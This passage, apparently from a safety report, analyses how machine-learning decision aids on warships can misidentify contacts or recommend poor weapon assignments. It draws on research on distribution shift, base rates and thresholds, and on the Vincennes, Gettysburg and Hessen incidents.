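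Zang and colleagues propose a better monitor, which compares the mix of classes in the detector's answers with the mix in its training data. It cut the error of the estimate to about 2 points with two classes and 6 with five. However, it assumes that each class of target is as common in use as in training. That suits a radar watching fixed buoys, but the share of hostile contacts around a warship jumps when fighting starts, so the monitor would report a real raid as a fault in the detector.

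Engineers call a model calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. According to the survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), calibration often breaks down when conditions change, and the scores can become too low as well as too high. The usual repair needs labelled examples from the new conditions, which a ship that has just encountered them does not have.

### Objects missing from the training data

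Some contacts belong to a class that the developers never included. In *AirGuard*, Luo, Chu and colleagues (2026) used simulated radar echoes from six drone models and nine kinds of bird to build a classifier that tells drones from birds. The classifier examines how the rotors or wings move and how the object's parts are spread along the radar's line of sight.

With all fifteen types in the training data, the classifier was right 99.4 per cent of the time. That figure probably overstates its accuracy, because each simulated flight appears 66 times with different noise and the researchers took their training and test images from one pool, so near-copies of the same flight are likely to be in both. In a more informative second experiment, they trained the classifier on only crows, eagles and two four-rotor drones, and then showed it the other types.

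| Object missing from the training data | Labelled "drone" |
|---|---|
| Four-rotor drone (DJI Avata) | 99.6% |
| Four-rotor drone (DJI Inspire 2) | 91.2% |
| Six-rotor drone | 66.8% |
| Eight-rotor Ehang, an electric aircraft of the passenger-carrying type | 4.5% |
| Kingfisher | 11.8% |
| Seagull | 10.6% |

The Ehang is much larger than anything else in the set, and the classifier called it a bird 95.5 per cent of the time. The classifier could answer only "bird" or "drone", and the Ehang's echo fell on the bird side of a boundary fitted to small drones and crows. Training on a broader set that included the Ehang raised recognition of that aircraft to 99.7 per cent. But the new set left out one of the original four-rotor drones, and recognition of the Avata fell from 99.6 to 88.4 per cent.

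The aid can also give a very high score to a wrong answer about an unfamiliar object. In the earlier example, raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 gave "missile" a share of 93.6 per cent. In a simple model, the raw scores grow in proportion to the measurements, so a contact with measurements twice as extreme gets raw scores of 8, 2 and 0. The share for "missile" then rises to 99.7 per cent, although this contact may resemble the training data less than the first one did.

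Developers can add a "none of these" answer, but this can introduce new errors. *Revolution of Wireless Signal Recognition for 6G* (2025), a survey of software that classifies radio signals, describes one classifier that detected 95.5 per cent of unknown signals when they were stronger than the noise. It was right about 86 per cent of the known ones. If an aid performed like that on radar contacts, some of the known objects it got wrong could be missiles. Rejecting every answer with a low score is not enough either, because unknown objects are too varied for developers to cover and some of them get high scores, according to another survey, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025).

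### Patterns that mean nothing

A model can give the right answer for a bad reason, because training strengthens any feature that correlates with the label. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, examined nine public collections of thermal footage of drones. Many of the frames carry timestamps, crosshairs or watermarks. If a mark appears mainly in frames that contain a drone, a model can learn to detect the mark, and it will fail on a camera that doesn't add one. Similarly, a ship's decision aid might learn to associate a radar setting with enemies if operators used that setting only in exercises, when most of the fast contacts were playing the enemy.

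Distant targets make such mistakes more likely. They fill only a few pixels and have little visible shape, which *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) identifies as one reason models rely on "shortcut patterns" specific to one data set. Models can perform much worse on other data. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025), one detector found 70 to 93 per cent of the targets in three standard collections, but 30 per cent in satellite images of tiny ships.

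Lenhard and her colleagues also trained detectors of two generations and several sizes on different combinations of three datasets. The training data affected the results more than the detector's generation or size, so a navy could not expect a larger model to solve the problem. Even the best combination missed more than 40 per cent of the drones. Misses were most common when the drone was very small, flew in front of buildings, or matched the temperature of the background. These detectors judged one frame at a time, whereas a combat system follows an object for many seconds with several sensors, so far fewer than 40 per cent of drones should go entirely undetected.

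### Why developers use simulated data

Examples of real attacks on ships are rare, which makes it hard to correct these mistakes with more and better examples. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Systems*, explains why military data are hard to get. Some data exist but nobody stores them, some are secret, and some are expensive because only fleet exercises and war games produce them. The rest do not exist, so developers have to simulate them.

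A French team funded by the defence ministry has measured how well simulated data can replace real data. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) trained models only on simulated images to recognise ten types of military vehicle, then tested them on real radar images taken from the air. Models trained with one simulator were right 80.6 per cent of the time, and those trained with another 86.4 per cent. Both simulators used the same three-dimensional models of the vehicles, so the difference of nearly six points came from how the programmers had simplified the physics. Combining the two sets of images raised the result to 87.9 per cent, but the models still mistook a fifth of the T-72 tanks for the similar T-62.

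Small details of the surroundings also affect accuracy. In a follow-up study, *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) changed only the simulated ground under the vehicles. Accuracy on real images was 77.9 per cent when the simulation left out radar reflections between the vehicle and the ground, and 86.4 per cent with the best of nine rough surfaces. Training on a mixture of all nine gave 86.5 per cent, without anyone having to know in advance which surface was right.

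That is a good result for models that had never processed a real image, especially as the team had taken its vehicle shapes from the internet and did not adjust them to match the test. But simulating how an object reflects radar is the easier part of the problem. For ship defence, the simulation also requires guessing how an enemy will fly the aircraft, because two identical drones, one sent to watch and the other to attack, may return the same echo.

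*DroneShield-AI* (2026) proposes a system for detecting drones and judging their intent. Its developers tested detection on real radio recordings, and the system missed 13 of 1,776 drone samples. They tested its judgement of intent only in simulation, where it was right 94.9 per cent of the time, against 89.9 per cent for a simple method that used eight statistics. Programmers decide what hostile flight looks like in a simulation, so the 94.9 per cent measures how well the system learned their rules. The system also judged 30 seconds of flight at a time, which is longer than a ship may have.

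### Deliberate deception

The opening scenario could result from deception. Cruz and colleagues point out that an enemy might send harmless swarms to teach the aid to ignore them. Leaked training data would help the enemy by revealing what the aid already ignores.

An enemy can also prepare an object or signal so that a classifier misreads it. *Weapons Systems Safety When Deploying AI Technology* (Berzins, 2021) reports that a Naval Postgraduate School project found no viable defence against such inputs in the published literature, although the project improved on the best earlier method. That review is five years old, and many such attacks alter a digital image, which is easier than altering what a ship's radar receives from a moving object. Navies used decoys against radar operators long before machine learning.

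A classifier that misidentifies 2 per cent of randomly chosen contacts could misidentify nearly all the contacts that an enemy has prepared to deceive it.

### How much a "hostile" label is worth

Suppose an aid has none of these faults. It labels 95 per cent of hostile tracks and only 2 per cent of harmless ones as hostile. Besides these two rates, a crew needs the base rate, the share of all tracks that are hostile, to judge how far to trust a "hostile" label. The table shows the results for 20,000 tracks in two situations.

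| | Patrol: 1 track in 200 is hostile | Raid: half are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks labelled hostile | 95 of 100 | 9,500 of 10,000 |
| Harmless tracks labelled hostile | 398 of 19,900 | 200 of 10,000 |
| "Hostile" labels that are right | 95 of 493 (19%) | 9,500 of 9,700 (98%) |
| "Harmless" labels that are wrong | 5 of 19,507 (0.03%) | 500 of 10,300 (4.9%) |

The aid is equally accurate in both columns. On patrol, four out of five "hostile" labels are false alarms because there are so many harmless tracks to mislabel. During the raid, the "hostile" label is nearly always right, but about one in 21 "harmless" labels is given to an attacker, compared with one in 3,900 on patrol.

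The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after the label = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

In this example, the aid labels 95 per cent of hostile tracks and 2 per cent of other tracks as hostile, so a hostile label multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by 0.95 ÷ 0.02 = 47.5. On patrol those odds start at 1 to 199, and the label raises them to 47.5 to 199, a probability of about 19 per cent.

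A learned classifier's score reflects the base rate of hostile tracks in its training data. Developers often balance their examples, because a model trained on 199 harmless tracks for every hostile one can reach 99.5 per cent accuracy by labelling every track harmless. If half the training examples were hostile, a well-calibrated score of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1 that a track is hostile, provided half of all tracks encountered are hostile. On a patrol with one hostile track for every 199 harmless ones, the same score means odds of 19 to 199, or an 8.7 per cent chance that the track is hostile. The junior officer in Cruz and colleagues' opening scene had a "95%" on his screen, with no indication of the base rate it assumed.

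Developers can correct a score for the base rate if they know it, but the base rate changes with the political situation, sometimes within hours. Berzins notes that hostile action is far more probable in an active conflict than in peacetime, whereas standard risk analysis treats such probabilities as fixed. His project found no method that accounted for this change.

A crew would rarely act on a single label. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also labels a contact hostile, the chance on patrol that it really is hostile rises from 19 to 92 per cent. Running the same model again is not an independent check, and using a second model may not be either, since Zang and colleagues warn that detectors with the same design and training data can make the same errors.

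### Moving the threshold

The aid labels a track hostile when the track's score passes a threshold, which the developers or the crew can move. The next table shows how moving the threshold changes the labels on the same 20,000 patrol tracks. It assumes that the scores of hostile and harmless tracks form two bell curves of equal width. The middle row shows the results for the aid described above.

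| Threshold | Attackers missed, of 100 | Harmless tracks labelled hostile, of 19,900 | "Hostile" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1.6 | 1,196 | 8% |
| Middle | 5 | 398 | 19% |
| Higher | 12.6 | 106 | 45% |

Lowering the threshold lets fewer attackers through but triples the number of false alarms. Raising it does the reverse. The right setting depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose that ignoring an attacker is *R* times as bad as firing on a harmless contact, and that a track has a probability *p* of being hostile. Holding fire then has an expected cost of *pR*, and firing has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Firing costs less when:

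*p* > 1 / (1 + *R*)

The crew should fire once the probability passes 20 per cent if *R* = 4, or 50 per cent if *R* = 1. *R* cannot be determined by experiment, and a single value will not fit every contact, because a mistake about an airliner is much worse than a mistake about a drone.

Developers can reduce both errors at once only by making the two curves overlap less, with a better sensor, better features or a longer look. *AVID* (2026), a data set of visible and infrared images of tiny aerial targets, measures this overlap for birds and drones with a standard metric, the Bhattacharyya distance *D*. If the two classes are equally common and their features follow bell curves, the error rate at the best threshold is at most ½*e*^(−*D*). For the curves in the table, *D* is 1.7, so the error rate can be at most 9 per cent, and it is actually about 3 per cent. If haze or distance cut *D* to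 0.5, about 16 per cent of answers would be wrong even at the best threshold.

### Is firing on a harmless swarm a safety problem?

Cruz and colleagues remark that firing on a harmless swarm may be no safety concern, but this assumes the objects are unmanned drones. The aid in their scenario has misjudged the swarm's intent, and the same aid may have identified the objects as drones. Luo and colleagues' classifier shows that a model can also badly misjudge an aircraft's type. Ships have mistakenly shot down crewed aircraft even without a machine-learning aid, as USS Vincennes did in 1988 and USS Gettysburg did in 2024.

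Even if every object is a drone, a missile that misses may come down near other ships, and each shot leaves the destroyer with fewer interceptors for a real attack. Destroying somebody's drone by mistake can also count as a mishap under the military standard the study cites, because the damage is unintentional.

The remark could also discourage investigation. The study lists the same failure modes for both of its ship mishaps, so the faults that make an aid fire on harmless drones could also make it miss an attack. A navy that recorded such a shot as wasted ammunition rather than an accident might not fix the fault before the aid encountered an airliner.

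## What have real misidentifications by ships shown?

Warships have fired on friendly and civilian aircraft several times. The cases below show how false identity data from a sensor or console can lead to a missile launch, and a learned decision aid on the same ship would receive much of the same data. Investigators have not reported that such an aid played a part in any of these cases, so the cases give no evidence of how often one would be wrong.

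### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. In *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official US inquiry, reconstructed the engagement from the ship's data tapes and compared the tapes with the crew's testimony.

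The cruiser was already in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. One of its guns had jammed, and when the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim another, books and loose equipment fell in the combat information centre. The crew also had reason to expect an air attack, because Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civil and military aircraft, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend.

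Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai 27 minutes late, on a route that led towards the ship. Its transponder answered IFF queries in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. Military aircraft can also answer in Mode II, and the crew had been told to associate Mode II code 1100 with Iranian F-14s.

| Time (GMT) | What the ship's computer recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
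| 06:47 | New contact 47 nautical miles away, Mode III | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, climbing through 6,160 feet, Mode III only | The identification supervisor announces Mode II code 1100 and a possible F-14; another operator tags the track "F-14" |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship reports an approaching F-14 to its commander; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
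| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire while warnings continue by radio |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reports of falling altitude begin at about 15 miles |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots | The ship fires two missiles; operators later recall about 7,800 feet, descending |

The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, about seven minutes after the radar first detected it. The captain, Will Rogers, had known of the contact for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire.

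### Was the computer wrong, or the crew?

Later accounts, including one that Cruz and colleagues quote, disagree about whether the computer was right. The tapes show that it was right on the main point. The airliner climbed from take-off until the missiles struck, the system recorded the climb correctly, and it never attached a Mode II reply to the track.

The F-14 label came from a separate device that the identification supervisor used to send IFF queries. It could receive replies from only one range at a time, and this window did not follow the aircraft. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, so the window stayed over the airfield while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far, and Fogarty concluded that the code behind the label could have come from a military aircraft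 parked on the ground. Another operator repeated the query and received only a Mode III reply, but the label remained.

The reports of descent are harder to explain. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer whose console should have shown the altitude rising. He may have read out the range, which was falling, and others may have taken it for altitude. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him.

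Three other operators supported the coordinator's account. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review of the investigation that it was not clear they had reached that account independently, so their agreement may have added little evidence.

It is fair to say that the crew misreported correct altitude data, but this description fits the F-14 label less well. The supervisor apparently read a real code correctly but attached it to the wrong aircraft, a mistake the device's design made easy. The displays were also poor, because the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. To tell whether the contact was climbing, the crew had to compare successive numbers on a small readout.

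In his first public statements, Crowe described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty found that the aircraft was slower, climbing and inside the corridor.

The ship's own reports contained the same kinds of error. Vincennes reported shooting down an F-14, and a later message gave the aircraft's altitude as 7,800 feet and descending. That figure matches the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreckage was falling. A developer who built training examples from such messages without checking the tapes would label the airliner as a descending F-14.

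### USS Gettysburg and two Super Hornets

Early on 22 December 2024, the crew of another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, mistook two US F/A-18 Super Hornets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The jets were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser fired a missile at each jet. One missile destroyed its target after the two crew members had ejected, and the other narrowly missed.

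The Navy published its findings a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the error to a lack of joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier's group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning sailors did not speak up firmly enough when something looked wrong. This short summary omits the equipment faults that the full report describes at length.

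Two systems should have marked the jets as friendly: IFF and Link 16, a radio data link that aircraft and ships use to share their positions and identities. Both had been failing for weeks. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, IFF information on the cruiser's displays was sometimes out of date or did not match the tracks the ship received from other units. Sailors had not properly reported these failures up the chain of command, and those on watch that night did not know IFF was not working.

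The ship's limited work with the rest of the carrier's group made this worse. Gettysburg coordinated the group's air defence but had operated with the group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (The Aviationist, 2025) reports that a shortage of refuelling ships cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The cruiser's crew had not helped to plan that night's air strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen, and members of the watch did not understand when the aircraft would leave and return.

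According to Air Force Times, the strike aircraft launched at about 5 p.m. Greenwich time on 21 December, and Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis retaliated sooner than expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence. The change surprised the captain of Gettysburg, who called his superiors to object. Later, as the jets flew back to the carrier, observers on the cruiser believed every friendly aircraft had already landed.

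Several other problems coincided with the jets' return. A new watch was taking over in the combat information centre. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar on an E-2D surveillance aircraft overhead was faulty. The jets appeared as "unknown". The crew had good reason to be looking for missiles, because the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones around that time, according to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

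Gettysburg fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. The officer in charge of the group's command watch did not give an order to stop until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. A faster order would probably not have saved the first jet, and it would have had to come within about a minute to prevent the shot at the second. The delay was still dangerous because the cruiser was also tracking a third Super Hornet, though it did not fire on that aircraft.

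Investigators concluded that, despite the equipment faults, sailors across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

The IFF software problem also affected other ships. A Navy officer told TWZ and other outlets that the Navy had found it "across the board". The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The IFF flaw was a common cause that could have led several ships to list the same friendly jet as "unknown".

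### The frigate Hessen and an American drone

The German frigate Hessen had just joined a European Union mission in the Red Sea when it fired on an American MQ-9 Reaper drone in late February 2024. The drone's transponder was off. The Maritime Executive's *German Navy Tried to Shoot Down an American Drone* quotes a German defence ministry spokesman as saying that the crew tried to check the drone's identity with allies, but communication "didn't work". Hessen fired two missiles, and both missed for technical reasons. Overt Defense's *German Frigate Hessen Shoots Down Two Houthi Drones In Red Sea* (2024) reported that Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, confirmed the firing.

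The frigate was operating outside the command and communications structure of the American-led mission in the same waters. The naval magazine marineforum later wrote that the drone was evidently not part of the allied picture. The crew correctly identified the object as a drone but was mistaken about whose it was. On 27 February the same ship shot down two Houthi drones.

In a more recent American case, on 4 December 2026, an aircraft rather than a ship shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected. The US military attributed the shootdown to "incorrect targeting", according to *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026). That phrase does not specify whether a sensor, a data link or a person produced the error.

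### From failure to mishap in each case

The three ship cases fit the chain from failure mode to mishap effect.

| Step | Vincennes | Gettysburg | Hessen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | An IFF code attached to the wrong aircraft; false reports of descent | IFF and Link 16 faults; a watch unaware of the IFF fault; poor knowledge of the flight plan | Transponder off; failed query to allies |
| Hazard | The crew holds an airliner as an F-14 | The crew holds two jets as cruise missiles | The crew holds an allied drone as a possible attacker |
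| Mishap | Two missiles hit the airliner | One missile destroys a jet; another narrowly misses | None, because both missiles missed |
| Mishap effect | 290 deaths | Loss of an aircraft | No damage to the drone |

Hessen avoided an accident only because its weapons failed. A navy that counted only accidents would miss this case, even though the crew fired without correctly identifying the drone.

Most entries in the top row do not appear in the two fault trees that Cruz and colleagues drew for a ship. Yet on a ship with a machine-learning aid, an operator could still attach a reply to the wrong aircraft, or a watch could take over without being told that a system was broken. Either error could corrupt the aid's inputs.

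### Would better automation have prevented the shootdowns?

The first evidence for automation in the Vincennes case comes from the official record. Fogarty concluded that if the captain had used the combat system as his only source of information, he "might not have engaged". General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. The available data could support the right identification, since two operators on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, took the same contact for a routine airline flight.

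Crowe disagreed, arguing that without the F-14 label the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the crew would probably have acted the same way. The contact was flying straight towards the ship and did not answer warnings. Its civil IFF code and position inside an airway were weak evidence that it was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft had used civil codes and at times followed airline routes. Crowe pointed out that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", which was a matter for human judgement.

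Crowe is convincing about the label, but less so in judging that the altitude was unlikely to have been decisive. Rogers was still weighing evidence. He had already held fire at 20 miles, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from the contact. A correct report that the aircraft was climbing might have delayed his decision or changed it.

Showing him that report did not require machine learning. Ordinary software could provide the option Fogarty recommended for showing altitude on the large screens. It could also make the IFF listening window follow the selected aircraft, which Fogarty asked the Navy to find a way to do.

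The radar operators on Vincennes could not judge a contact's size. A learned classifier working with a more detailed radar echo might have distinguished an Airbus A300 from an F-14, since the Airbus is nearly three times as long, although an aircraft flying straight at the ship shows little of its length. Speed would have helped little, because an Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots and Iranian F-14s on patrol flew at 350 to 400.

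The aid's answer would also have depended on which records its developers used. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the area issued 150 radio challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. A model trained on these challenges alone would start with odds of about 62 to 1 that a contact was a military aircraft rather than an airliner. But at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Oman air traffic centre in a single week that July. Comparing those flights with the 28 or so military aircraft challenged in an average week gives odds of about 63 to 1 in favour of an airliner. The comparison is rough, because the centre covered a different area and ships did not challenge every military flight.

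If the climb, the civil code and the route together were 50 times as likely for an airliner as for a military aircraft, the model trained on challenges would still put the chance that Flight 655 was a military aircraft at about 56 per cent. The model that started from general traffic would put it at about 0.03 per cent, given the same correct data.

For Gettysburg, the argument for automation is simpler, since working IFF should have identified the jets. But a learned aid would not have repaired IFF, and it could easily have repeated the crew's error. An aid has to treat a missing reply as weaker evidence that a contact is hostile when the equipment is faulty. In the invented example below, the odds that a contact is hostile are 1 to 20 before the query, and hostile aircraft never reply. To get the odds after a missing reply, divide the starting odds by the share of friendly aircraft whose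 replies fail to appear.

| State of the ship's IFF | Friendly aircraft with no reply on the display | Chance that a silent contact is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 2% | 71% |
| Intermittent | 50% | 9% |
| Dead | 100% | 5% |

An aid trained only on ships with working IFF would return 71 per cent in all three situations. If it also used Link 16 as supporting evidence, that system's faults could raise the figure.

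Other data could have lowered the figure. Investigators found that the new watch had "multiple data points" suggesting that the aircraft were friendly, according to The Washington Times (2025). An aid that kept a history of each aircraft since take-off, or compared the tracks with the carrier's landing schedule, might have combined those clues faster than sailors who had just started their watch. But it would have needed the schedule, and the cruiser's crew did not properly understand the plan for the aircraft's return. An identification aid also would not have made the group's command watch order a ceasefire any sooner.

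The cases also support opposite conclusions about how far a crew should trust its equipment. On Vincennes the computer had the correct altitude but the crew relied on spoken reports, so a rule to trust the computer might have saved the airliner. The same rule would not have protected the Super Hornets in the Gettysburg case, where investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. Such overreliance, known as automation bias, also comes up in discussions of the 2003 Patriot missile shootdowns.

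A learned aid aboard Hessen might have recognised the drone as a Reaper, which is much larger than most attack drones, if its developers had included Reapers in the training data. That would have strongly suggested who owned it. Otherwise, the aid would have had the same information as the crew, which was that the drone had no transponder signal and no entry in the allied picture. A shared list of allied flights would have been a more direct remedy, and it requires an agreement between two missions rather than a better classifier.

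The simplest useful automation for Gettysburg would have checked the IFF equipment before judging any contact. The carrier's group knew which aircraft it had launched, so ordinary software could have compared that list with the IFF replies reaching the cruiser. If several friendly jets were airborne and their replies were missing or out of date, the software could have warned the new watch that a missing reply was now only weak evidence that a contact was hostile.

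## How can a correctly identified threat still get an ineffective response?

After identifying an attacker correctly, a crew still has to decide which threat to deal with first and what to fire at it. A decision aid can get this wrong even if every label on the screen is right. It might recommend too few interceptors for the most dangerous missile, or a launcher that has just failed.

### Ranking threats and assigning weapons

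Threat ranking gives each hostile track a value, which usually reflects what the threat is likely to hit, how much damage it would do and how soon it will arrive. Weapon-target assignment then divides the available weapons among the threats. Operations researchers have studied this problem since the 1950s. The standard version looks for the assignment with the lowest expected loss:

expected loss = Σᵢ *V*ᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)

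*V*ᵢ is the value of threat *i*, and *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that shot *j* destroys it. The product, taken over all the shots assigned to that threat, is the probability that the threat survives them all.

Suppose a frigate has three interceptors left and two missiles are coming in. One is heading for an aircraft carrier and has a value of 10. The other is heading for the frigate and has a value of 4. Each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of destroying either missile, and there is no time for a second round of firing. The last column shows what the aid would calculate if its data wrongly gave each interceptor a 0.95 chance of destroying the missile heading for the carrier.

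| Shots at the carrier missile | Shots at the frigate missile | True expected loss | Loss calculated with the wrong data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.27 + 4 = 4.27 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.1 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 + 0.36 = 3.36 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 + 0.11 = 10.11 | 10.11 |

The best plan is to fire two interceptors at the carrier missile and one at the frigate missile. An aid can find this plan by assigning one interceptor at a time to the missile where it most reduces expected loss. The first interceptor goes to the carrier missile and reduces expected loss by 7. The second goes to the frigate missile, where it reduces expected loss by 2.8, and the third goes to the carrier missile, where it reduces expected loss by 2.1.

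With the wrong data, the aid calculates that one shot is almost certain to destroy the carrier missile and that a second would reduce the expected loss by less than 0.5. A second shot at the frigate missile would reduce it by 0.84, so the aid recommends one shot at the carrier missile and two at the frigate missile. The true expected loss is then 3.36, which is 60 per cent higher than necessary and about four times what the aid predicted.

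This happens only when the data are badly wrong. Any figure from 0.1 to 0.9 for the carrier missile would still lead to the right plan. The mistake would also do no harm if the frigate had four interceptors, because the aid would correctly recommend two for each missile. Such an error is therefore hard to find in testing, since the aid can pass many simulated raids before one in which the wrong number changes the plan. A mistake in ranking can do just as much harm. If the aid swapped the two values, it would again recommend one shot at the carrier missile and two at the frigate missile.

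Assigning interceptors to threats one at a time finds the best plan if the interceptors are all alike. The problem is much harder if the chance of success differs for each pairing of weapon and threat, since 20 different weapons and 10 threats allow 10²⁰ assignments. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), which applies a large language model to the task, notes that the problem is NP-complete. This means no known method is always fast on large cases.

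Assigning a single ship's weapons may be a small enough problem for ordinary software to solve. *Heterogeneous Defensive Naval Weapon Assignment*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, describes an aid that assigns a ship's weapons to a swarm by integer programming, a standard way of searching over whole-number choices. The aid runs on a general-purpose laptop and could continuously give the operator recommendations. A poor response by one ship is therefore more likely to come from wrong inputs or a wrong objective than from a failure to find the best plan.

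### Wrong calculations, misfires and old data

Cruz and colleagues do not use this formula, but three of the failure modes in their ballistic missile and ship scenarios fit it well.

They call the first a failure of "countermeasure calculation" and say little about what it covers. Examples include using a wrong kill probability and treating shots as independent when they are not. The formula gives the carrier missile a 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 chance of surviving two shots. But if the missile makes a turn that the first interceptor cannot follow, the second will probably miss for the same reason. In the extreme case, where the two shots always hit or miss together, the missile's chance of survival stays at 0.3 and the expected loss doubles from 2.1 to 4.2.

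The study's remedy is again to keep the aid consistent with the concept of operations, and also to have it take the crew's recommendations into account. This would correct a wrong kill probability only if the concept of operations contained the right one or the crew knew it.

The study also lists a failure of "misfire protocol". Suppose one of the two interceptors meant for the carrier missile never leaves its launcher. If the aid still counts it as fired, the carrier missile faces only one shot and the expected loss is again 4.2. If the frigate has a fourth interceptor and the aid registers the misfire at once, a replacement brings the expected loss back to 2.1. To plan that replacement, the aid needs a fault signal from the launcher, an up-to-date list of working weapons and an instruction to recalculate. Cruz and colleagues repeat their remedy for calculation errors, which includes none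 of these. They come closer in their separate list of hazards common to computer systems, where they note that the aid must have information about failed components and plan around them.

**Outdated data on enemy weapons** can make the values wrong as well as the kill probabilities. Suppose the enemy has fitted the missile heading for the frigate with a larger warhead, which raises its true value to 16, but the aid's file still lists 4. The recommended plan of two shots at the carrier missile and one at the frigate missile has an expected loss of 5.7. Firing one shot at the carrier missile and two at the frigate missile would reduce it to 4.44. Cruz and colleagues recommend updating the data at least monthly. This is sensible for weapons that intelligence services know about, but a navy may not learn of a new missile until an enemy fires it.

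Their ship tree also lists "ineffective engagement recommended by AI" under ineffective response, but this entry only restates the hazard. One remedy they propose for it is a study of how friendly forces behave. That could improve identification, but it would not help an aid choose a weapon for a threat it has already identified.

When kill probabilities are uncertain, a crude rule can be a reasonable alternative to an optimised plan. In *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) modelled a defence that fires a fixed number of shots in each round, checks which threats have survived and fires again. They proved that spreading each round's shots evenly over the remaining threats, which requires no knowledge of kill probabilities, is optimal if all the threats are equally hard to destroy or if the defence has only two shots per round.

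They also proved that, for mixed threats, the even rule takes only a limited number of extra rounds on average, however large the raid, if the number of shots per round grows at least in proportion to the raid's size. This is less reassuring for a ship that has time for one or two rounds. They judge that the rule performs worst when the defence has to destroy everything by a deadline. It also ignores the value of each threat, so it would not give a carrier any extra protection.

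### Poorly chosen objectives

An aid with perfect data will still recommend bad plans if its designers gave it the wrong quantity to optimise. The standard formula covers only one raid. Every extra shot lowers the expected loss a little, and the formula assigns no value to interceptors kept for later.

Suppose a ship has four interceptors and faces a single missile with a value of 10. Firing all four leaves an expected loss of 0.08, and firing three leaves 0.27, so an aid that uses the formula will recommend firing all four. Now add a probability *r* that a second missile of the same kind arrives before the ship can reload. With nothing left to fire, the ship expects to lose a further 10*r*. With one interceptor in reserve, it expects to lose 3*r*. Keeping one back is better if:

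0.27 + 3*r* < 0.08 + 10*r*

This is true once *r* is above about 2.7 per cent. In most wars, a captain would think a second missile far more likely than that.

Chen and colleagues replace the standard objective with three others: the average time needed to clear the raid, the probability of destroying every threat by a deadline, and the number of shots fired before the deadline at threats not yet destroyed. They recommend one policy for the first two objectives and a different policy for the third.

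In the frigate example, the probability of destroying both missiles is 0.91 × 0.7, or about 64 per cent, whichever missile gets the second shot. An aid that maximised this probability would therefore rate both plans equally, although the expected loss is 2.1 for the plan that protects the carrier and 3.36 for the other. Chen and colleagues propose this objective for defending a single ship or base, where it makes sense because one hit can be catastrophic, but it is a poor choice for a group of ships that differ greatly in value.

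Their third objective is meant to save ammunition but would not solve the problem of the second missile. The model requires the defence to fire its full number of shots in every round until the raid is over, so a policy can avoid wasting shots on destroyed targets but cannot hold any back.

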